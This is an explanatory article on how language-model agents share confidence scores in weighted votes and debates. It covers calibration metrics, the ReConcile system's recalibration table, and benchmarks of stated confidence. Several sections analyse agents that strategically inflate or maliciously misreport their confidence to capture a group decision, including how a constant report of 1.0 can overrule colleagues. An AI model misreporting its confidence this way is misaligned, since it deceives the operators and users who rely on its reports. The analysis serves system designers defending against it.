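# Sharing confidence between language-model agents, and how overconfident agents exploit it

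## Confidence, calibration and weighted votes

A language-model agent is a language model that answers a question and exchanges messages with other models. Developers often give several agents the same question and combine their answers, hoping that the group will be right more often than any one member. Many of these systems collect a confidence from each agent, an estimate between 0 and 1 of how likely its answer is to be right, and give more weight to the more confident agents. This weighting helps if those agents are right more often, but otherwise it can lead to capture, where one agent or a minority overrides better-informed members and decides the group's answer.

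### Groups, votes and debates

The simplest way to combine answers is a majority vote, where a program puts the question to, say, five agents and returns the most common answer. Multi-agent debate adds an exchange of answers. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version in which each agent first answers alone. The program then pastes the other agents' replies into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer, and it can repeat this for several rounds. In one of the paper's problems, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent answered 225 gems and the other 595, which is correct (175 + 140 + 280). After reading the other's working, the mistaken agent changed its answer to 560, while the other kept 595. After another round, both answered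 595.

In an early experiment with three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds of debate, accuracy on arithmetic was 67% for a single agent, 69% for a majority vote and 82% for debate. Later results have been less favourable to debate. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran five copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on seven benchmarks. A single agent averaged 72.1%, a majority vote 76.9%, and the best of nine debate set-ups only 73.8%. Their explanation is that if each agent shifts its belief according to how many of its peers gave each answer, whether right or wrong, then under their assumptions its expected belief in the right answer stays the same from one round to the next.

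Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, reconcile this with the more optimistic theory. In their account, debate is neutral when the agents are symmetric, and it corrects errors when at least one reply fits the truth distinctly better than the others and the other agents pick up on it. Adding confidence numbers to the replies is an attempt to create that asymmetry deliberately, since the numbers may hint at which reply is right when nobody can tell the group.

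*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measures how much accuracy a perfect hint about which model to trust would add. Among 15 models on a hard multiple-choice test, the best single model scored 85%, while at least one model was right on 97% of the questions. A perfect hint would therefore gain 12 points over the best model, and no vote over the models' answers, weighted or not, can exceed 97%. On an easier mix of questions, the available gain was 4.4 points, and the best of four programs that picked a model by reading the question captured about 9% of it. A model gives its confidence after working on the question, so that number might contain information that the question alone does not.

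### Where the number comes from

Stated confidence, often called verbalized confidence in papers, is the probability an agent gives in its output that its answer is right, as in "Answer: B. Confidence: 0.8". It adds one line of text and works with any model, including those available only through a company's API.

Token-probability confidence is computed from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer. If the model put probability 0.8 on the letter B, its confidence in B is 0.8. For longer answers, the designer has to choose how to summarize the token probabilities. Yoa and colleagues use the lowest token probability in the answer and a measure of how widely the model spread its probability across possible tokens at each step. They call in a second agent only when these measures suggest doubt.

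One drawback of these probabilities is that each applies to a single wording of an answer. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in two forms. Suppose a model puts 0.5 on the first and 0.4 on the second. The reply it prints then has a probability of at most 0.5, even though the model has put 0.9 on Paris. However, token probabilities are arguably harder to tamper with than confidence scores the agent writes, provided that the group's operator reads them directly from the model, because anyone who controls an agent's prompt can have it write 0.99.

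### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 0.8 confidence are right. Discrimination is a separate property. It is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the average confidence. The difference matters a lot for voting. In an invented example, three agents each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

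- The graded agent reports 0.9 on 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 0.6 on the other 50, of which 30 are right.
- The flat agent reports 0.7 every time.
- The overconfident agent reports 0.95 whenever it is right and 0.85 whenever it is wrong.

| Agent | Expected calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.205 |
| Flat | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| Overconfident | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.219 |

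Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. The graded agent's confidence is 0.1 too high on half its answers and matches its accuracy on the other half, so its ECE is 0.05. The discrimination column, which papers report as AUC or AUROC, gives the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence. Ties count half, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. An answer given at 0.9 confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

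The flat agent has a perfect ECE, but its confidence is useless for choosing between answers because it attaches the same number to its 30 errors as to its 70 successes. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classifiers, points out that replacing a model's top probability on every question with its overall accuracy reduces ECE to zero but removes all information about which answers are doubtful. The overconfident agent, by contrast, has the worst ECE in the table, yet a group that knew its habits could read 0.95 as "right" and 0.85 as "wrong" and never be misled. Recalibration means mapping an agent's stated confidence to another number in this way, either by a fixed rule or by a fit to its past accuracy. It can correct the level of an agent's confidence, but it cannot add discrimination that the original numbers lacked.

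The Brier score mixes the two properties. It equals the score of a flat, calibrated agent (here 0.21), plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit, called resolution, for sorting answers into groups that differ in accuracy. For the graded agent, that is 0.21 + 0.005 − 0.01 = 0.205. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, agreement among a model's repeated answers, and a signal taken from inside the model. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to tell apart, but agreement among repeated answers had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence.

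The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that an agent gets its best expected score by reporting its true belief. If an agent believes it has a 0.7 chance of being right, its expected penalty is 0.21 when it reports 0.7 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49) and 0.25 when it reports 0.9. Some other sensible-looking scores reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the plain distance between confidence and outcome, the same agent's expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1.

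### The best weights for independent voters

A confidence-weighted vote counts each agent's answer in proportion to some function of its confidence. ReConcile, a debate system from 2023, takes its weights from stated confidence, for instance. Which function is best? For a two-way question the answer is over forty years old and comes from economics. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, proved that if the voters err independently, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and each voter's accuracy p is known, then the group is right most often when each vote has the weight

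log(p / (1 − p)),

the natural logarithm of that voter's odds of being right.

Suppose three agents have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and the first says yes while the other two say no. If yes is true, the chance of this pattern is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If no is true, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The evidence favours yes by four to one, so the group should side with the first agent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives each agent a weight, 2.20 for the first and 0.41 for each of the others. Since 2.20 exceeds 0.41 + 0.41, the first agent always decides the vote, and the group is right 90% of the time, compared with 79.2% under a simple majority.

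Now suppose the 0.9 is wrong and the first agent is right only 60% of the time. The weights have not changed, so it still decides alone, and the group's accuracy falls to 60%, the same as that of any one member. A simple majority of three such agents would reach 64.8%.

A modest exaggeration is enough for one agent to control the vote. With two colleagues at 0.6, an agent outweighs both once its odds exceed 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.692, so an agent that is right 60% of the time need only report 0.70. The weight rises steeply as reports approach 1. A report of 0.99 has a weight of 4.60, enough to outweigh eleven agents at 0.6 who all disagree with it. If the 0.99 is accurate, the group should follow that agent, because the odds are 99 to 1 on its side and about 86 to 1 on the other. If the agent's true accuracy is also 0.6, the group is right 60% of the time,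 while a majority vote of the other eleven would have been right about 75% of the time.

Letting one member decide can still be reasonable. Berend and Sapir, in *Between the expert and majority rules*, cite simulations in which the accuracies of three voters are drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1. Following the best voter alone was optimal in 67.5% of cases, and a simple majority in the other 32.5%. With five voters, a simple majority was optimal in only 2.2%. In the three-agent example, weighting gains 10.8 points if the reported 0.9 is genuine and loses 4.8 if the true value is 0.6, so a designer who sees at least a one-in-three chance that the report is genuine should still use the weights. This reasoning assumes that false reports occur at a fixed rate, so it fails against an agent that chooses when to send them.

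The theorem also uses one fixed number per voter, the voter's average accuracy, so the flat agent's 0.7 is exactly what the rule needs. Systems that share confidence instead use a separate number for each answer, to try to detect when a usually good agent is likely to be wrong. Their advantage over a simple track record depends on discrimination. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) notes that when the agents are copies of one model, their track records are identical and the optimal rule reduces to a simple majority. In that case, only a per-answer signal could distinguish their votes.

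The theorem assumes that each agent's accuracy is known, which causes problems when accuracy has to be estimated from a short record. An agent that got all ten of its test questions right has an estimated accuracy of 1, so the formula gives it infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, analyse a gentler weight for short records, the estimated accuracy minus one half. With this weight, an agent with an estimated accuracy of 0.99 can outvote at most four agents at 0.6, but the group can no longer take full advantage of an outstanding member.

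With more answer options, a very confident agent also outweighs fewer of the less confident ones. For K options, Ai and colleagues derive the weight log((K − 1)p / (1 − p)). With four options, an agent at 0.99 outweighs three agents at 0.6 who agree on a rival answer, but not four. Agreement is strong evidence when mistakes are independent, because they would scatter over the three wrong options, but language models do not err independently. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A simple majority is therefore not a safe alternative when confidence numbers are bad, because eleven agreeing agents may amount to far fewer than eleven independent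 opinions.

Debate makes the votes still less independent. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, work through a committee of three in which two members copy the first. A simple majority vote is then as accurate as the first member. With the accuracies above, copying raises the group's accuracy from 79.2% to 90% if the first member is as good as the others believe, and lowers it from 64.8% to 60% if the first member is only 60% accurate, like the others. The weighted vote gave the same figures. An agent that sounds sure enough for the others to copy it can therefore decide the group's answer even when every vote counts equally.

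### Three faults that look alike

When an agent sends a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.99, the other agents see only the message. At least three different faults can cause such a message, and they need different remedies.

The first is honest overconfidence, where the agent reports the confidence it arrives at, but that number is too high. This is common. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled three small models on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as the right ones. Recalibration helps if confidence still tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes such a case, in which confidence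 was consistently higher than the success rate but still useful for ranking.

Agents can have an incentive to overstate their confidence. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's private belief from the confidence it reports and treats the gap as "distinct from intrinsic model miscalibration". An agent may hold a calibrated belief of 0.6 but report 0.7 because a higher report gives it more influence over the outcome. A prompt or training reward that favours being selected is enough to cause this, without any human-like ambition. Recalibration is a weak remedy, since an agent that benefits from influence can raise its reports again once the group starts to discount them. Changing how high reports are rewarded is more direct. A proper scoring rule alone may not be enough, because it guarantees honest reporting only when the agent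 has no other reward.

Hostile misreporting aims to make the group wrong. A member that does this is usually called a Byzantine agent, meaning one that may behave arbitrarily, through error or hostility, without the others knowing which one it is. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026) lists some ways a member can become persistently unreliable: it may be weak, out of date, badly prompted or compromised. Payments for honest reports do little against an agent that does not care about the payment. A record of past answers can help more. On two-way questions, the log-odds formula gives a negative weight to a member that is wrong more often than right, so its vote counts against the answer it names.

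With enough graded answers, an operator can begin to tell inflation, honest overconfidence and hostility apart. Inflation should shrink when the operator asks for the same confidence but nothing depends on the reply, while honest overconfidence should stay the same. A hostile agent may be most confident on the questions it gets wrong. But each of these comparisons needs many questions with known answers, and a group voting on a new question has only the agents' messages.

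## ReConcile: voting by stated confidence

In *RECONCILE*, Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023) had three language models discuss a question and then vote, with each vote weighted by the model's stated confidence. The models were OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the design is still in use. Habicht, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Contextual Understanding for In-Car Conversational Systems*, reused its phases with newer models to judge whether a car's voice assistant had recommended a suitable restaurant.

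### The three phases

In the first phase, each agent works alone. It reasons step by step, then gives an answer and a confidence between 0.0 and 1.0. Chen and colleagues relied on stated confidence because they treated the models as black boxes.

The second phase is a discussion of up to three rounds. A program groups the answers (for example, two "yes" and one "no") and lists under each the explanations and confidences of the agents that gave it. Each agent reads this summary, states which points it agrees or disagrees with, and gives a new answer, explanation and confidence. The discussion stops as soon as all three agents agree. On a set of school mathematics problems, only 12% of questions went through all three rounds.

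The prompts also contain examples of human explanations that corrected each agent's answers. The researchers chose practice questions that an agent got wrong at first and right after it was given an explanation. ChatGPT, for instance, answered that the tongue is not part of a creature's head until it was told that the tongue is inside the mouth, which is part of the head. Each agent's prompt includes four such examples for each of the other two agents. The examples are meant to show it how to persuade them.

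In the third phase, the program converts each agent's confidence into a weight, adds up the weights for each answer, and picks the answer with the highest total. The weights matter only when the three agents still disagree after the discussion.

### The recalibration table

Chen and colleagues recalibrate the agents' confidences before using them as weights, with a fixed table that stretches the upper end of the scale. They do this because language models almost always report high confidence, which makes it hard to tell a sure answer from a doubtful one. With raw confidences, an agent at 0.9 has only an eighth more weight than an agent at 0.8. The last column below, added for comparison, gives the log-odds weight, which is the best weight for independent voters whose confidences are accurate.

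| Stated confidence | Weight in ReConcile | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | unlimited |
| 0.9 up to 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.94 (at 0.95) |
| 0.8 up to 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.73 (at 0.85) |
| above 0.6, up to 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.85 (at 0.7) |
| anything else | 0.1 | 0.41 (at 0.6) |

Each range excludes its upper end, so a report of exactly 0.9 gets a weight of 0.8. A report of exactly 0.6 falls into the bottom row.

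Chen and colleagues set these numbers by hand and used the same table for every agent and dataset. A 0.9 from Bard therefore counts the same as a 0.9 from Claude 2, even if one of them is right more often at that level of confidence. The team considered fitting a curve to graded answers, as some later systems do for each agent, but decided against it because a fitted curve needs many examples and ReConcile is meant to work from a handful.

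The weights in the table are close to those from the log-odds rule. Only the ratios between weights matter in a vote, so we can rescale them. Multiplying the log-odds weights in the lower four rows by 0.28 gives 0.82, 0.49, 0.24 and 0.11, which are nearly ReConcile's numbers. On the same scale, the weight of 1.0 would suit an agent that is right about 97% of the time. The table is therefore a sensible choice if agents' stated confidence matches their accuracy, but ReConcile used a table because agents were overconfident.

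Chen and colleagues also show that the rescaling lowers expected calibration error. This is plausible, since an agent that reports 0.95 and is right about three times in four looks better calibrated once 0.95 is read as 0.8. But the lower error is weak evidence that rescaling improves the vote, because halving all five weights would also change the calibration error without changing the outcome of any vote.

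### How much of the gain comes from confidence

In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues ran each set-up at least three times on 100 randomly chosen questions from each dataset. Most of the detailed results are for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan. ReConcile, which combined ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2, scored 79.0%. GPT-4, then a much stronger model than any of the three, scored 75.6% alone, and the best debate among three copies of the same model scored 71.3%. On the full StrategyQA test set, ReConcile scored 78.4%, against 72.7% for Claude 2, its best member.

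To see which parts were responsible, Chen and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Version | Accuracy on StrategyQA | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 79.0 ± 1.6 | |
| No confidences, majority vote | 77.7 ± 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Answers not grouped | 76.7 ± 2.5 | 2.3 |
| No examples of convincing explanations | 74.5 ± 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Three copies of ChatGPT | 72.2 ± 2.1 | 6.8 |

Confidence matters least, with a loss of 1.3 points, or about one question in a hundred. If the margins are standard deviations over three runs, that loss is about 1.1 standard errors and could easily be chance, while the loss from using a single model is about 4.5 standard errors.

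A second comparison kept the discussion and changed only the voting rule. The weighted vote scored 79.0% (±0.5), a simple majority 77.1% (±1.3), and following the most confident agent 74.7% (±2.1). This looks better for the weights, since the weighted vote's 1.9-point lead over the simple majority is more than twice the standard error on the same assumption. However, the weighted vote's margin is ±0.5 here and ±1.6 in the table above, although both describe the same system with the same average score. Three runs are too few to estimate the margin reliably.

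The simple majority vote, which scored 77.1%, ignores confidence, but the agents had apparently still seen each other's confidence scores during the discussion. The version that also removes those scores from the discussion did no worse, at 77.7%. There is no sign here that the agents benefited from reading how sure their peers were.

Picking the answer of whichever agent reported the highest confidence gave the most worrying of the three results. It scored slightly lower than any single agent did from the second round on (76.7% to 77.7%). Since the choice of agent matters only when they disagree, this suggests that high confidence was a poor guide on the disputed questions, though a margin of 2.1 points leaves room for doubt. The weighted vote could still have gained something by overruling a majority only when the gap in confidence was wide.

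Chen and colleagues also tried other sets of weights. A simple majority scored 0.76 on StrategyQA and 0.83 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Raw confidences scored 0.78 and 0.84, and the published table 0.79 and 0.85. Four other hand-made tables scored between 0.77 and 0.79 on StrategyQA and between 0.82 and 0.84 on GSM8K. Recalibration therefore added one point to the raw-confidence vote on each benchmark. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the published table is the best of seven rules compared on two of the benchmarks used to evaluate the system. The simple majority's StrategyQA score also differed by about a point between two reports, from 77.1% in the earlier comparison to 0.76 here.

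Even the two-point advantage of raw confidence over a simple majority on StrategyQA is hard to explain by the weights. With three agents and a yes-or-no question, a raw-confidence vote can overrule two agreeing agents only if their confidences add up to less than the third agent's, which is at most 1.0. At least one of the two would have to report a confidence below 0.5, which rates its own answer as probably wrong, so it should have given the other answer. Unless agents reported such low confidence fairly often, or failed to give a usable answer, the two rules should have produced almost identical results, and the difference is more likely to be noise.

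Most of the improvement came from discussion. Before any discussion, ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 scored 71.0%, 71.7% and 73.7%, and their weighted vote scored 74.3%. If their errors had been independent, a simple majority vote would have scored about 81%, so the three models were failing on many of the same questions. Two rounds of discussion raised the weighted vote to 79.0% and each agent to about 77%, but a third round brought no further improvement.

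Chen and colleagues report that the agents reached consensus on every question by the third round, in which case no choice of weights could affect the final answer. This cannot be quite right, because the agents' scores in that round (77.0%, 76.7% and 77.0%) differ from the group's 78.7%, and full agreement would have made all four equal. Still, the agents must have disagreed on few questions by then, so the vote had little left to decide.

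Larger tests with newer models have not strengthened the case for confidence. In *Reasoning Consensus*, Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran ReConcile three times with four small open models on 1,619 questions from seven benchmarks. It scored 69.5%, against 69.0% for a majority vote over the same number of generated answers, and used about twice as many tokens. ReConcile was 4.9 points ahead on medical cases but 5.5 points behind on questions about where a character in a story would look for an object, where Parulekar and colleagues suspect that the debating agents persuaded each other of the same wrong answer. Mixture-of-Agents, in which models rewrite their answers after reading the others' but exchange no confidence numbers, scored 70.3%. Parulekar and colleagues left the examples of convincing explanations out of ReConcile's prompts, so their result may understate what the full design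 can do. They did keep the confidences, though, and in a separate test by Stan and Napoletano on 4,500 trials, a confidence-weighted vote scored 73.2%, against 73.4% for a plain plurality.

Most of ReConcile's gain probably came from different models reading each other's work. Confidence may have added a point or two on StrategyQA, but the experiments are too small to show that it added anything.

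### Two agents at 0.75 against one at 1.0

Suppose two agents answer "yes" with a confidence of 0.75 each, and a third answers "no" with a confidence of 1.0. With raw confidences, "yes" wins by 1.5 to 1.0. ReConcile's recalibration table lowers each 0.75 to 0.3 and leaves the 1.0 unchanged, so "no" wins by 1.0 to 0.6, and a single agent overrules the other two.

Whether this is a mistake depends on how often a report of 1.0 is correct. If the three agents err independently and the pair's 0.75 is accurate, the pair's answers favour "yes" by nine to one, so siding with the third agent is right only if its reports of 1.0 are correct more than 90% of the time. If they are correct only 75% of the time, "yes" is the right answer in three out of four such disputes, and ReConcile picks the wrong answer in those three. If one of the pair copied the other during the discussion, the threshold for siding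 with the third agent falls from 90% to 75%.

The table does not check which of these cases applies, and it gives an agent a strong reason to report 1.0. An agent whose true confidence is 0.75 would gain a third more weight in a raw-confidence vote by reporting 1.0, but would more than triple its weight under ReConcile's table. This follows from the published weights, not from an experiment, since Chen and colleagues tested no agent that misreported its confidence.

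An agent that always reports 1.0 outvotes two colleagues who side against it if both report less than 0.9 and at least one reports less than 0.8. If both report at least 0.8 but less than 0.9, the vote is tied at 1.0 each. The agent also beats a pair reporting 0.95 and 0.6, by 1.0 to 0.9. The pair wins only if one of them reports 1.0, or if one reports at least 0.9 and the other more than 0.6. Language models often do report 0.9 or more, so the colleagues would not lose every dispute, but they would tend to lose when they were being appropriately cautious.

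An agent's voting weight can change without any dishonesty. In an example from Chen and colleagues, Bard considered whether ten gallons of seawater could crush a six-year-old. Without examples of convincing explanations in its prompt, Bard compared the weight of the water with the weight of the child and answered "yes" at 0.7. With them, it compared the volume of the water with that of a human body, decided that the child would probably drown, and answered "yes" at 0.95. The answer was correct both times, and the second argument was arguably worse, but Bard's weight in the vote would have risen from 0.3 to 0.8. Chen and colleagues observed that all three agents tended to become more confident with these examples. If a prompt raises one agent's confidence more than the others', that agent gains influence whether or not its accuracy has improved.

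The table at least limits the damage, since no report can count for more than 1.0. In a larger group using ReConcile's weights, an agent reporting 1.0 would outvote three agents reporting 0.75, whose weights total 0.9, but lose to four, whose weights total 1.2. With only three agents, as in the original experiments, two that each report 0.9 can still overrule a third that reports 1.0, by 1.6 to 1.0.

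## ConfidenceBench and other tests of stated confidence

ReConcile's hand-set table is based on a 2023 guess about how stated confidence relates to accuracy. Tests from 2026 provide better evidence. A few recent models state confidence that matches their accuracy fairly well on short questions, but others state almost the same high confidence whether their answers are right or wrong.

### Fifteen models and one volunteer

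*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a test of 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The first author wrote them by hand and keeps them private so that they cannot turn up in a model's training data. There are 50 of each of four kinds:

- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table
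- calculations that a single rounding slip would ruin
- single words from well-known books, such as the fifth word of a chapter of a Harry Potter novel
- questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026

Each of 15 models answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100 with each answer. The baseline is a Brier score of 0.1875, the expected score for a model that guesses at random and reports 25% (0.25 × 0.5625 + 0.75 × 0.0625). One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question. The last column below, added for comparison, gives the Brier score each would have received by reporting its overall accuracy every time.

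| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with a flat report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 |
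| GPT-5, low reasoning | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

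Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model, but Claude Opus 4.6 was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.069 against Gemini's 0.086. Opus 4.6 also scored slightly higher, though the two scores are equal after rounding. The difference is clearer in the last column, which shows how much each model's stated confidence improved on giving the same confidence for every answer. The improvement was 0.079 for Opus 4.6 but only 0.040 for Gemini, because much of Gemini's score came from its accuracy.

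Both models beat the volunteer, but only by 0.002, which is less than either model's variation between runs (0.006 and 0.012). A single volunteer is also a weak human baseline. The volunteer's reported accuracies on the four kinds of question (88%, 92%, 56% and 28%) average 66%, but the reported overall accuracy is 70.5%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

Five models scored worse than the baseline, although all five were right more than half the time. A model that guessed at random and reported chance-level confidence would have had a better Brier score. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst by a wide margin. Nearly all its confidence reports were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and its accuracy was similar in both ranges.

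Flash-Lite is also one of the newest Google models in the test, and its result is the main evidence that newer models are not always better calibrated. But it is a small model, and each line of larger models improved with every release. Claude Opus went from 0.191 to 0.149 to 0.103, Claude Sonnet from 0.251 to 0.183 to 0.145, and Gemini Pro from 0.213 to 0.103. Similarly, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that stated confidence is often too high but tends to improve as models become more capable.

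The scoring probably makes some of the OpenAI models look better than they are. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer 19% of the time, mostly because it declined to reproduce words from copyrighted books. The scoring treats each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, which it penalizes far less than a confident mistake. The unknowable questions are also flawed. The stronger models answered far more than a quarter of them correctly while still reporting about 25% confidence, so the answer options may have contained clues.

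### Harder questions and newer models

A model's overall score can hide overconfidence on some questions and underconfidence on others. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, most of them older than those in ConfidenceBench. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school admission test and underconfident on easier science and reading questions. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. One explanation is that confidence responds only weakly to difficulty, so it doesn't fall enough on harder questions or rise enough on easier ones.

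Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary only the difficulty of the task. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability. On the hardest version, where the guess must be within one year, the models reported 34% on average and the real figure was 10%.

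Claude Haiku 3's stated confidence hardly changed with difficulty, so its overconfidence rose by almost exactly ten points for every ten-point fall in the best achievable accuracy. DeepSeek-R1's overconfidence rose by only half a point for the same fall. Models marketed as reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.037 on this test, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models.

In later models, though, reasoning ability has not ensured that stated confidence matches accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six of them on 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, asking each question three times. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90 or more, averaging 98.5, and 83% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave 97 answers a confidence of 90 or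 more, and 95% of those were right. It gave another 20 a confidence in the 80s, and 65% of those were right. After irrelevant documents were added, Fable 5 gave six answers a confidence below 60, and only one of those was right. GPT-5.6-sol still gave 118 of its 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more.

The test is small, and its automatic grader marked some right answers wrong because of their format, such as "8.4M" instead of "8.4 million". The 16-point gap therefore probably overstates GPT-5.6-sol's overconfidence. The grader does not affect the difference in how the two models use the scale.

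Discrimination can also vary a lot among one company's models. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports a discrimination of 0.92 for GPT-5, 0.87 for GPT-4.1-nano, which is older and small, and 0.64 for GPT-5-nano. Each model answered only 108 questions, so the exact order is uncertain. But GPT-5-nano did respectably on ConfidenceBench and came last in this study, so a good score on one kind of question is weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

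### Why the stated number is too high

Some of the overconfidence comes from instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, before and after instruction tuning. The tuning raised accuracy by about four points but also raised the calibration error of token-probability confidence from 0.06 to 0.19. Putting the question in the usual chat format raised the error further, to 0.22.

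The next experiment tested whether a model rates an answer more highly when the answer appears to be its own. The answer appeared either in the assistant's part of the conversation, as if the model had already given it, or in the user's part. The model then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Each question was tested with all four of its options, so three quarters of the answers were wrong. When asked for a percentage, the models rated the same answer 18 points higher on average if it appeared as their own. The gap was 11 points for GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the study.

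This suggests an easy remedy of presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence. On MMLU, this cut the calibration error of stated percentages by 18 points. Some of that drop is arithmetic, because almost anything that lowers confidence reduces the error when only one answer in four is right. Even with the new framing, the models' confidence in the four options added up to well over 100%.

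The bias may also affect debates between agents. An agent usually receives a peer's reply in its prompt, much like a user's message, so it may overrate its own answer compared with an equally good one from a peer.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause inside the model. Each layer of a language model produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Researchers can treat this list as a point in space and look for directions along which a property, such as the chance of a right answer, increases.

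Miao and Ungar first looked for a direction in a model's activations that predicts its accuracy. They had each model attempt each question 50 times and recorded how often it was right. They also saved the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and fitted a weighted sum of them to predict the success rate. In Qwen2.5-7B, the prediction had a correlation of 0.80 with measured accuracy, so the activations contain a good deal of information about whether the model will succeed.

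Next, they asked the model how likely it was to solve each problem, without having it solve any, and fitted a second weighted sum to predict the number it stated. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0). Two random directions in such a large space would also be nearly perpendicular, so this shows only that the two are about as unrelated as random directions. Comparing ten directions for each property gave a similar result. The stated number seems to depend mostly on something other than the information that best predicts accuracy.

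Measured a different way, the directions agreed mildly (up to 0.26) when the model only rated itself, but were strongly opposed (down to −0.63) when it rated itself and solved the problem in one reply. In ReConcile and many other systems, models also do both in one reply. However, Miao and Ungar asked the model to state its confidence before the solution, whereas in ReConcile models state it afterwards, so the result may not apply to ReConcile.

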